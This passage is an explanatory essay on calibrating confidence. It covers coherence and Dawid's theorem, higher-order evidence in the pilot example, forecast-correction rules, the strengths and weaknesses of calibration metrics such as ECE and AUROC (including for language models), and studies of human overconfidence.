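The general proof has the same form. Let f be the relabelling, and take n possibilities that the agent thinks equally likely, exactly one of which is true. Their new credences must add up to 1, so n × f(1/n) = 1 and f(1/n) = 1/n. Any k of them together must then have credence k/n, as before, so the relabelling changes nothing.

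The result holds only if the correction depends on the stated probability alone. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower an 80 percent chance of rain to 70 and raise the chance of a dry day from 20 to 30, provided that she doesn't also lower her 80 percent chances of dry weather. Similarly, the agent could correct its confidence in its answers about geography without changing its confidence in its opinions about numbered balls.

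Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that if one relabelling improves all of a person's numbers, those numbers weren't coherent. They think this is often true of people in experiments, whose answers vary with the wording of the question and the scale they are given. A correction worked out under one set of conditions could therefore make the numbers worse under another. They would rather give people prompt, clear feedback, so that the numbers need no correction.

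### Dawid's verdict on coherence

Coherence requires a forecaster to give probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run, yet poor calibration is common and no sensible forecaster would rule it out. The requirement conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might really happen. Dawid accepts a version of this rule that exempts events nobody needs to take seriously, such as a dart landing on one exact point. He writes that his confidence in coherence as a universal theory "is shaken", and he does not conclude that forecasters should ignore a bad record.

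Dawid recommends that a forecaster treat her own probabilities the way a hospital treats a computer program for diagnosis, which it uses while the program seems to work and modifies or replaces when the predictions clearly go wrong. He admits that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to help. For instance, a forecaster might adjust her probabilities of rain until each one matches how often it rained, and still be badly calibrated on days that follow a wet day.

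The statistician Joseph Kadane defended coherence in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. He argued that no finite run of results can contradict a claim about an infinite one, and that it seems reasonable to expect to learn nearly everything about tomorrow's rain in the infinitely distant future. He also noted that the theorem assumes a great deal, because to have the distribution Π, a forecaster must never forget anything relevant and must decide in advance how she would respond to every possible discovery, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet.

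This last point greatly weakens the case against correction. Nobody has such a distribution, so a person who lowers 0.9 to 0.7 isn't departing from one. The theorem describes what a perfect reasoner would expect of herself, and being right only 70 percent of the time at 0.9 confidence is good evidence that an agent isn't one.

### A first answer as a thermometer reading

If a thermometer has read two degrees too high all week, people subtract two degrees from today's reading. In 2009 the philosopher Roger White asked what follows if we treat ourselves and others as thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that, on this approach, a belief is a reading of the world and deserves as much trust as the instrument that produced it.

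Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, develops the comparison with an example about a party. Carmen infers from two facts, both from a perfectly reliable source, that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. Then she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get this kind of reasoning wrong 20 percent of the time. Christensen holds that her credence should drop to about 0.8. Corrections can also raise a credence. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow might learn that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. If she is planning a picnic and hoping for dry weather, her 0.6 is probably too low.

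Much of the conflict with Dawid's theorem disappears if the agent's first answer is only evidence it uses to form a credence. Suppose an agent has an impression that it would express as 0.9, but knows that 70 percent of the propositions that gave it this impression were true. It can then settle on a credence of 0.7. It never had a credence of 0.9 to correct, and the theorem applies to its credence of 0.7.

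The agent has to distinguish its readings from its credences. The agent with 1,000 beliefs should correct a first answer of 0.95 to 0.80, its hit rate at that strength, and stop. If it then looked up 0.80 in the same record, it would correct the number again to 0.70, but 0.70 is the hit rate for beliefs that started at 0.80.

Carmen's case is harder to reconcile with coherence. Her two facts entail her conclusion, so the laws of probability don't allow her to be certain of the facts and only 0.8 sure of the conclusion. Christensen prefers not to treat the credences in his model strictly as probabilities, because that would require Carmen to be perfect at logic.

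### Roush's rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush proposed a rule in 2009 that fits self-correction into ordinary probability theory. Let P stand for the agent's credences and PR for objective probability. A point on the agent's calibration curve for a proposition q then has the form PR(q | P(q) = x) = y, which means that q has an objective probability of y when the agent believes it to degree x. The rule is

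P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

Suppose an agent has 0.9 confidence in a proposition q, then learns that propositions like q have a 70 percent chance of being true when its confidence is 0.9. Together, these facts suggest that the objective probability of q is 0.7. Under the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis formulated in 1980, people should match their credences to the objective chances they know about, so the agent should move to 0.7.

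Roush uses objective probability because credences alone leave almost no room for self-doubt. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.995 in q and knows that she does. She can't coherently be 5 percent confident that she is both highly confident of q and wrong, because her credence that q is false is only 0.005. But she can coherently suspect that the objective probability of q, given that someone like her is so sure of it, is only 0.8, as long as she is not perfectly certain what her own credence is. This suspicion conflicts with the Principal Principle until she lowers her credence.

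Under the rule, an underconfident agent becomes more confident, and a short record has less influence than a long one. The rule's weak point is the step from the calibration curve to the objective probability of q, which is justified only if the agent knows nothing else that bears on how reliable this belief is. The choice of reference class therefore matters here too. If the agent with 1,000 beliefs used its overall record, it would lower its map-based belief about the Danube from 0.95 to 0.80, although its beliefs from maps needed no correction.

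### The pilot's fuel

Philosophers usually discuss self-correction with the example of a pilot deciding how far to trust a calculation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, from *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support either "enough" or "not enough" to degree 0.99, and she correctly calculates that they support "enough". Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this height reach the right conclusion only half the time.

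The altitude is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well Aisha is reasoning or what her other evidence supports. The gauges and maps are her first-order evidence. A fuel leak would be evidence that she will run out, but the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. A colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to become less confident.

Calibrationism is the view that a person's credence should equal her expected reliability, so Aisha should have a credence of 0.5 in having enough fuel. Expected reliability is an average over the possibilities. If she thought there was a 40 percent chance that she was hypoxic and a 60 percent chance that her calculation was as good as usual, her credence should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.79. If an oxygen monitor on her finger then gave a normal reading, she could go back to nearly 0.99.

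Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, points out that calibrationism needs a second principle, so calibrationists also require people to estimate their reliability independently of the reasoning in question. Otherwise, a cocky pilot could agree that pilots at this height are right only half the time, then repeat her calculation and find again that she has enough fuel. Since that was her original conclusion, she could infer that this must be one of the times she got it right.

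### Schoenfield's dilemma

Aisha gets a number from calibrationism, but the view does not yet determine which proposition the number is for. It could be the conclusion she reached or the one her first-order evidence actually supports. Suppose two pilots have the same readings, which support "enough fuel". One calculated properly and the other made a mistake, and both learn that pilots in their condition judge correctly 60 percent of the time.

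| | Calculated properly | Made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Enough fuel | Not enough fuel |
| Credence in "enough fuel" if the number goes to her conclusion | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Credence in "enough fuel" if it goes to what the evidence supports | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Schoenfield argues that the first version makes it too easy to count as rational. Suppose a woman has an excellent record of reasoning about coins after her morning coffee. One morning, after her coffee, she sees a coin land heads 100 times, commits the gambler's fallacy and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Because her expected reliability is high, this version implies that she should be confident of tails, and that her confidence is rational however badly she reasoned.

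A calibrationist might reply that her record doesn't give her good enough reason to think she is reliable this time, because her evidence doesn't support her conclusion. Schoenfield answers that a bad record would then be no reason to doubt yourself when your evidence does support your conclusion. Aisha is in that position, so the calibrationist would have to give up the verdict that she should doubt herself, which calibrationism was supposed to explain.

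A weaker calibrationism might claim that matching one's reliability is necessary for being rational but not sufficient, because good reasoning is also necessary. The woman with the coin would then have no rational credence. Any credence other than her expected reliability would break the rule, and a credence equal to it would still be irrational because of her mistake.

The second version, which the philosophers Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend, avoids making rationality too easy to achieve. It requires the pilot who made a mistake to be 0.6 confident that she has enough fuel, even though she has just concluded that she doesn't and can't tell that she went wrong. If she learned that pilots in her condition were right 90 percent of the time, she would have to become 0.9 confident that she has enough. So on this version, the more reason she has to trust her calculation, the less she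 should believe its result. Schoenfield finds this puzzling, and she also finds the version unmotivated. If the pilot must respond to what her readings support even when she can't see it, it is hard to explain why she needn't also be as confident as those readings warrant.

### Keeping to the first-order evidence

Opponents of calibrationism think that Aisha's credence in having enough fuel should stay at 0.99, because her gauges and maps support that conclusion as strongly as before and her altitude doesn't count against it. In Schoenfield's version of the example, the readings entail that she has enough fuel, and extra information can't change that. If people ought to believe what their evidence entails, Aisha ought to believe she has enough.

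These opponents disagree about what she should think of her own reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "steadfasters" say she should dismiss the warning and remain confident that her evidence supports her conclusion. "Level-splitters", who include Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Timothy Williamson, say she should stay confident about the fuel while accepting that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence.

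Both positions are hard to accept in practice. A steadfast pilot who set off across the Pacific with passengers would seem reckless, even if her calculation happened to be right. Horowitz points out that a level-splitting pilot could build a false record over several such flights. She could count each confident conclusion as correct because she believes it, and infer that altitude has never affected her. A record is evidence of reliability only if the agent's beliefs are checked against something other than her own confidence.

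Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, traces the disagreement to two ways of judging a policy: by how accurate people would be if they succeeded in following it, or by how accurate they would be if they planned to follow it. A pilot who succeeds in giving 0.99 to whatever her readings support has an expected Brier score of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a pilot who gives 0.5 (lower scores are better). But a hypoxic pilot who plans to give 0.99 to what her readings support will give it to the wrong answer half the time, for an expected score of about 0.49, so Aisha does better to plan on 0.5.

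This explains why both sides seem right. "Believe what your evidence supports" is excellent advice for anyone who can follow it, but higher-order evidence is evidence that one can't follow it. This explanation does not settle which way of judging a policy determines what is rational, though someone who cares about what to do in the cockpit has good reason to prefer the second way.

In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye describes the dispute as a clash between two principles and defends a revised calibrationism. She imagines a detective who learns that a drug has made him form opinions about murders as if by tossing a coin. The first principle is that people should believe what their total evidence supports. The guilt of a suspect, Jack, is still the best explanation of the fingerprints and the testimony, so under this principle it seems the detective should go on believing that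 Jack is guilty. The second principle, also plausible, is that he should not hold a belief that he thinks came from an unreliable process.

Ye's discussion of calibrationism focuses on evidence about reliability, which includes more than evidence of bad reasoning. A drugged doctor who overlooks symptoms may reason perfectly from the ones she notices and still give the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, if an agent is right only 70 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.9, its record doesn't show whether it reasoned badly or had poor information. If the problem was poor information, even an opponent of calibrationism can accept a correction. A doctor who knows that she overlooks symptoms, for example, should treat "I saw no rash" as weaker evidence that there was none.

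### Correcting forecasts as results come in

Foster and Hart approach self-correction without asking what is rational. Their rule replaces each forecast with the past hit rate for forecasts of that value. If it has rained on 40 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast so far, the next forecast of 70 percent becomes 40 percent. The forecaster can apply the rule without knowing the final hit rates.

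They prove exactly how well this works. The refinement score, R, is the Brier score that the original forecasts would have had if someone had replaced each number with its final hit rate. Let B be the Brier score of the corrected forecasts after t days, and N the number of different forecasts that the original forecaster used. Then

0 ≤ B − R ≤ N(ln t + 1)/t.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows, so the corrected forecasts eventually do nearly as well as if the forecaster had known the final hit rates from the start. Not knowing them makes little difference because each new result changes a running average less than the previous one did.

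For the agent with 1,000 beliefs, N is 3 and the formula allows a shortfall of up to 0.024. This limit is more than the 0.00975 that the agent could gain from perfect correction, and it would fall below that gain only after nearly 3,000 beliefs. The shortfall is usually much smaller. If the agent's true and false beliefs came in random order, the rule would lower its Brier score from 0.217 to about 0.212, roughly halfway to the 0.207 it could reach with hindsight.

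The guarantee holds for any sequence of weather, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecaster look bad. It covers only the Brier score, so the corrected forecasts may still be poorly calibrated. Foster and Hart have a second method that also guarantees calibration, to within a small margin, by choosing some forecasts at random. This works even in a world like the one Oakes described, because the weather can't depend on a number that hasn't been drawn yet.

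An agent can follow the simple rule coherently if it adopts the rule from the start. The rule gives a chance of rain after every possible run of wet and dry days, and together these chances form a coherent probability distribution over whole sequences of weather. Dawid's charge of incoherence applies to an agent that starts with one distribution and switches to another when its forecasts do badly.

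Even with the guarantee, the agent can't conclude that its next belief at 0.9 has a 70 percent chance of being true. The guarantee limits the average score over a long run, whatever the next result is. It also requires a long run of checked forecasts, which Aisha doesn't have for calculations made while short of oxygen. She has to use other pilots' records and decide which pilots are enough like her.

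The theorem compares the corrected forecasts with the forecaster's own way of sorting days, which may be poor, rather than with the best response to the evidence. A calibrationist can cite the theorem as a reason to plan on correcting oneself. But a steadfaster can accept the proof and agree that using the corrected number is a sensible precaution for people who misjudge their evidence, while denying that the corrected number is the credence their evidence supports.

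## What a calibration test can and cannot show

An agent that uses its track record to correct its confidence needs a reliable record, so someone has to test its beliefs. For each belief, a calibration test needs only a number for its strength and a verdict on whether it is true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks for language models already supply both. Yet none of the reports they reviewed on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives a calibration result.

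### Running the test

The tester first chooses questions whose answers can be checked. The questions should resemble the beliefs the tester wants to learn about, since a quiz full of trick questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. The agent answers each question and states the strength of its belief before learning any results, because knowing the outcome could influence the number. The tester then sorts the answers into bins by strength, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the fraction of correct answers in each bin with the bin's average strength.

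Researchers usually sum up the comparison with the expected calibration error, or ECE. This is the average gap between strength and hit rate, ignoring its direction and weighting each bin by the number of beliefs in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here N is the total number of beliefs, n_b is the number in bin b, s_b is their average strength and h_b is their hit rate. The agent with 1,000 beliefs, whose gaps were 0, 0.10 and 0.15, has an ECE of

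0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.075.

If 315 of the 400 weakest beliefs had been true instead of 240, the agent's mean strength would have matched its overall hit rate, but its ECE would have doubled to 0.15. (Some researchers square the gaps instead, which gives the calibration part of the Brier score.)

### Where the bins go

Suppose an agent holds 100 beliefs at strength 0.82, of which 92 are true, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are true. It is 10 points too cautious in the first group and 10 points too sure in the second. If the tester puts all 200 beliefs in one bin, the average strength and the hit rate are both 0.85, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If the tester splits them into two bins at 0.85, the ECE is 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the way binning can hide opposite errors as a basic weakness of the method.

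The choice of bins can also change which of two agents looks better. A second agent that is 5 points too sure in both groups has an ECE of 0.05 with either choice of bins, so it looks worse than the first agent with one bin and better with two. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, report that such reversals happen in practice, where the ranking of methods for estimating a model's confidence can depend on the number of bins and on whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers.

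Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but they leave fewer beliefs in each bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a forecaster knows and announces the true chance of rain every day. The chance varies evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and she never announces the same number twice. If the tester gives each number its own bin, every bin holds one day and has a hit rate of 0 or 1. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is then at least 1/3, and averages about 0.48, however long the test lasts. Another forecaster says 51 percent every day, which is slightly miscalibrated because it rains on about half the days. After enough days his ECE is close to 0.01, so he scores better than she does even though her forecasts are the true chances.

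### How much luck can explain

Suppose an agent's beliefs at 0.9 really do have a 90 percent chance of being true, and a tester checks 50 of them. The observed hit rate will vary from one sample to another, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 points. If 42 of the 50 are true, the hit rate is 84 percent. That looks like overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated agent would do at least this badly about one time in eight. With 500 beliefs the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the same 84 percent would be strong evidence.

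A small test can also miss real overconfidence. An agent that is right only 84 percent of the time when it reports 0.9 confidence will still get 45 or more answers right out of 50 about one time in six. A tester who checks ten bins also has about a 40 percent chance of finding a gap of at least two standard errors in one or more of them, even if the agent is calibrated in all ten.

Even a calibrated agent will have an ECE above zero by chance, because a gap in either direction counts as positive. If the agent with 1,000 beliefs had been perfectly calibrated, its ECE would have averaged about 0.016, so its ECE of 0.075 is far too large to be due to chance. With only 100 beliefs in the same proportions, a calibrated agent would average about 0.05, and a result of 0.075 would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

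### Questions that stand or fall together

These standard errors apply when the questions are independent. As an example of complete dependence, suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent has no idea which. Before the first toss, the agent should give heads a credence of 0.5 on each of the next 100 tosses. But all 100 will land the same way, because they depend on the same fact about the coin. The hit rate will therefore be either 0 or 100 percent, and the agent will look badly miscalibrated even though 0.5 was the right credence for every toss.

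Milder dependence does the same damage on a smaller scale. If the results of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the standard error for n beliefs at strength p becomes

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If someone holds 50 beliefs at 0.9 confidence and is well calibrated, the standard error of the share that turn out to be correct is about 4 percentage points, assuming the beliefs are right or wrong independently. A correlation of 0.1 between them raises it to about 10 points. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because the standard error never falls below about 9.5 points. Someone who forecasts the result in every district of one election has this problem if a single polling error could affect all the districts.

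The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic pundits is harder to judge. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) quotes his finding that optimists gave a probability of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time. An optimist's forecasts about share prices and African growth may rest on the same view of the world, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Two unusually bad decades could explain the optimists' record, but the pessimists' forecasts would then have come true more often. Only an unusually uneventful period could explain both records, and even that would have to account for gaps of 50 percentage points or more between forecast and outcome.

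Feedback removes much of the problem. If the agent sees the first toss of the trick coin, it can assign probability 1 or 0 to all the others. Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters doesn't require independence, because his forecaster learns each day's result. But feedback also lets an agent pass the test without knowing anything.

### Passing in ignorance

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test on any sequence of wet and dry days, provided she chooses some of her forecasts at random. Each day she announces a chance of rain and then learns whether it rained. With enough days, she can make the gaps between the chances she announces and how often it rains on those days as small as she likes, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes.

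The forecaster needs to randomize because the weather could depend on her forecast, as in the world Oakes described. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said 50 percent or less and keep it dry whenever she said more. Each probability she announced would then differ by at least 50 points from how often it rained on the days she announced it.

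Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version of the method. The forecaster always gives either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of rain. She passes if it rains on at most half of the 25 percent days and at least half of the 75 percent days. Suppose she is failing both conditions after 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Distance from one half | Problem, weighted by share of days |
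|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 36 | 0.10 too wet | 0.06 |
| 75% | 40 | 16 | 0.10 too dry | 0.04 |

For the next day, she says 25 percent with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4, and 75 percent with probability 0.6. If it rains, a forecast of 25 percent makes the larger problem worse, while a forecast of 75 percent makes the smaller one better. Weighted by the size of the problems, the expected harm of 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 cancels the expected benefit of 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. On a dry day the harm and benefit switch places and again cancel. Her errors therefore cannot grow steadily, whatever the weather. Each new day also counts for less in the running averages, so both problems shrink towards zero. When only one of the two forecasts has a problem, she makes the other forecast. With a longer list of possible forecasts, the same method passes stricter tests.

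Foster and Vohra's survey has a shorter proof, which treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Suppose Nature had to announce the probability of every possible sequence of weather before the game began. The forecaster could then be calibrated by calculating the chance of rain each day. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that she also has a random strategy that does as well whatever Nature does, even when she has to commit to it first. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't construct it.

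### Harder tests

Calibration is an easy test in some ways, but a stricter one may not catch an ignorant forecaster either. The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if she knows how the test works, she can pass it with practically the same probability as a real expert. His result applies to any test that has two reasonable properties. It must end after a finite number of days, and it must be very likely to pass anyone who announces the true chances, whatever they are.

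Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests that can run forever before passing anyone, as long as any failure comes on a particular day and doesn't depend on what the forecaster would have said later. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, removed the requirement that failures come on a particular day, for tests that use only the daily forecasts and the weather. His theorem covers every "Borel" test, a mathematical class that includes nearly anything a tester could write down. He also proves that an ungameable test exists outside this class, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to run the test.

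Testers can do better by asking the forecaster to state at the start the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes. In an example from Pomatto's lectures, the outcomes are white and black swans. The tester finds a number n so large that, according to the forecaster, there is less than a 5 percent chance that the first n swans will be white and a black one will appear later. She fails if that happens. A true expert fails less than 5 percent of the time. An ignorant forecaster who picks at random from a list of theories could fail whichever one she picks, because the first black swan could appear after the largest n for any theory on the list. However, n may be enormous, and she passes if no black swan ever appears.

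Comparing forecasters is more practical than certifying one alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true chances, a simple test can identify that forecaster in a fixed number of days. Proper scores such as the Brier score can also compare forecasters, but they can't certify a single forecaster unless the tester already knows how predictable the weather is. An ignorant forecaster may also need too much computation to pass a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that she could pass only if she could factor large numbers efficiently.

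### Agents who are not gaming the test

Most people who take calibration tests aren't using Foster and Vohra's method, and many couldn't, because it requires the result of each forecast before the next one and so can't be used in a quiz without feedback. A contestant who knows nothing can still be calibrated on two-option questions by tossing a coin for each answer and stating 50 percent confidence. But she can't expect to be right on 90 percent of the answers she gives with 90 percent confidence unless she knows something, even if it is only that the more familiar option is usually correct in questions like these.

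The theorem undermines the inference that a forecaster with a good record knows about the weather, but a calibrated record is still useful to people who relied on the forecasts. If it rained on 70 percent of the days when the forecaster said 70 percent, anyone who took that number at face value over those days faced the risk they expected. This holds for users with very different stakes, because Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that long-run calibration in the usual squared sense carries over to every bounded proper score. If an agent fails a long test on independent questions, its numbers were wrong, but a pass doesn't show how it got them right.

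An agent can also produce an uninformative record without intending to cheat. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's ECE will approach zero if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Developers who select models only for low ECE could therefore choose one whose confidence doesn't help them find its mistakes.

### Adding a test of discrimination

A tester can check whether confidence separates true beliefs from false ones by measuring the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). If each true belief is paired with each false one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true belief has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tests language models in English and African languages, points out that a model that gives every answer the same confidence has an AUROC of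 0.5, however low its expected calibration error (ECE).

The agent with 1,000 beliefs has 690 true ones and 310 false ones, which make 213,900 pairs of one true and one false belief. The true belief is stronger in 93,600 pairs, and the two are equally strong in 71,700. Ties count as half, so the agent's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is (93,600 + 35,850)/213,900, or about 0.61. To draw the curve, the tester plots the share of true beliefs above each possible cut-off against the share of false ones. At a cut-off of 0.95, those shares are 35 percent and 19 percent.

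AUROC can't reveal overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the strengths. The mix of questions can also distort it. Suppose an agent holds 100 geography beliefs at 0.9, of which 90 are true, and 100 chemistry beliefs at 0.6, of which 60 are true. Within each subject the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent can't tell its true beliefs from its false ones. Over both subjects the AUROC is 0.70, only because the agent knows it is better at geography. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* deals with this by sorting questions into ten levels of difficulty and comparing languages within each level.

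### Testing within subgroups

Testers can find other hidden errors by checking calibration separately for different groups of cases. Suppose an agent holds 200 beliefs with confidence 0.8, half about history and half about science, and 90 of the history beliefs and 70 of the science beliefs are true. The overall hit rate is 0.8, which matches the agent's confidence, but the agent is too cautious about history and too sure about science.

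The result of a calibration test depends on which groups of forecasts the tester checks. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet days, and a forecaster says 50 percent every day. She is calibrated over all days, and also over odd days and even days separately. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so a tester who looked only at those days would see that she had missed the pattern.

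For AI systems that carry out long tasks, it is important to group confidence estimates by stage of the task. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the stages can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a task. They therefore require an agent's estimate of whether it will finish the task to be calibrated at each stage separately, so that early caution can't offset later overconfidence.

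Splitting beliefs into smaller groups makes chance errors larger. For 300 beliefs at 0.95, the standard error is 1.3 points, but if they are split into ten groups of 30, it is 4 points for each group. Even if the agent is calibrated in every group, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will show a gap of two standard errors. A determined cheat can also pass subgroup tests in the long run. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster who randomises can eventually be calibrated in every group that a computer program could pick out from the past weather. For agents who aren't cheating, these tests are still one of the best ways to find where their confidence is too high or too low.

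### Measuring the error without bins

Researchers have proposed many replacements for binned ECE, but no replacement can reliably estimate the true calibration error in every situation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) makes this precise. Suppose a forecaster's rain probabilities are spread between 0.4 and 0.6 and never repeat. If each number is the true chance of rain, she is perfectly calibrated. But if rain always follows some of these exact numbers and never follows the others, in a pattern too fine for anyone to see, her squared calibration error is about 0.25. Her records look alike in both cases, so any estimate of this error must be wrong by about 0.125 or more in one of them, however many days of data the tester collects.

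An agent who uses only a few round numbers avoids this difficulty. For other agents, testers have to assume that the hit rate changes fairly smoothly with strength, which is usually reasonable. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses SmoothECE, which smooths the data instead of dividing it into bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a curve that converts each confidence into a corrected one. For the ordinary ECE, the curve only has to show correctly whether each confidence is too high or too low.

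To compute Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, the tester sorts the beliefs by strength. Each belief's miss is its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) minus its strength. The tester multiplies each miss by the next one in the list and averages the products. Suppose an agent's hit rate is 0.7 for strengths around 0.9. Its true beliefs miss by 0.1 and its false ones by −0.9, for an average of −0.2. The product of two neighbouring misses therefore averages (−0.2)² = 0.04, which is the squared gap between strength and hit rate. If the tester had squared each miss by itself, the average would have been 0.25, mostly because of chance in individual outcomes. The average value of rankECE is zero only if the agent is perfectly calibrated, and it never exceeds the true squared calibration error. In a wide range of experiments, rankECE came closer to that error than binned estimates did.

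Other measures differ on what counts as a large error. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like this. It rains on 75 percent of days, and a forecaster says 74 percent before every wet day and 76 percent before every dry one.

| Measure | What it measures | Her error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin for each number | Average gap between strength and hit rate | 0.385 |
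| Distance from calibration | How far the numbers must move, on average, to become calibrated | At most 0.01 |
| Cutoff calibration error | Largest total error in any one range of strengths, as a share of all cases | 0.195 |

Suppose it rains on 75 percent of days, and a forecaster gives a chance of rain just under 75 percent on wet days and just over 75 percent on dry days. Her forecasts are almost calibrated, since saying 75 percent every day would make them perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 75 percent will carry it on every dry day and no wet ones. Distance from calibration is easy to estimate, but it doesn't detect this problem. Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff error because testers can estimate it from a finite record, and because a small value guarantees that users can't gain much from any adjustment that keeps the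 forecasts in the same order. They think this is enough in practice, since nobody takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent but leaves it at home when the chance is higher.

All of these measures leave forecasters tempted to hide information. Hartline and colleagues show that under every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster can replace all her numbers with their average and never look worse. In their own measure, the tester cuts the scale from 0 to 1 at a random point, adds up the misses on each side, and sums the squares of the two totals. The score is the average of that sum over all possible cuts, divided by the square of the number of forecasts. In the earlier example, a forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain in two cities halved her expected calibration score by saying 0.7 for both. On the new measure, her expected error is 0.10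 either way. When the cases are a random sample, honest forecasts do strictly better than any others.

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) study how much people lose by relying on miscalibrated forecasts. They prove that no measure can both limit the losses of everyone who takes each forecast exactly at face value and approach zero for every calibrated forecaster as the record grows. Their solution is, roughly speaking, to have users round the forecasts first, treating 71 and 72 percent alike, so that a tester can collect enough cases at each value to estimate how much users could lose. Binned ECE can also do this, but halving its error takes about eight times as many forecasts. Their new measure, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, needs close to the fewest forecasts possible.

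## Whether people are overconfident or the tests make them look so

Most calibration tests on people have used general knowledge questions, and for decades the results seemed to show that people are overconfident. In a typical experiment, reported in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 71 people 200 two-choice questions, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. People chose an answer to each question and wrote down the probability that it was right, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1.0 for certainty. Their confidence averaged about 0.74, but only about 64 percent of their answers were right. Even when they wrote 1.0, they were wrong about one time in six.

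All but five of the 71 people were overconfident to some degree. Men were slightly more confident than women and knew slightly more of the answers, so both groups were overconfident by 10 points. About half of the participants had read three pages of instructions that explained calibration with worked tables, and they did no better than the rest. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that people weren't simply misunderstanding the scale. They also cited an earlier experiment that reduced overconfidence by asking people to list reasons their chosen answer might be wrong.

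According to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people who give a probability of 0.9 on moderately difficult questions are typically right about 75 percent of the time. But the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and even its direction, depends on the questions, so a listener can't correct for it by treating every 0.9 as 0.75.

### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident when they know almost nothing. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook by Scott Plous, describes an experiment in which people judged whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of pictures. They were right 53 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 68 percent. When people predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47 percent of the time and 65 percent confident. People are often underconfident on questions they get right more than 80 percent of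 the time.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People lower their confidence when questions get harder, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues compared, the share of correct answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. Expertise in a subject made no difference to calibration when questions were equally hard. Psychology graduate students got 76 percent of questions right in both psychology and general knowledge, and were about equally well calibrated on the two.

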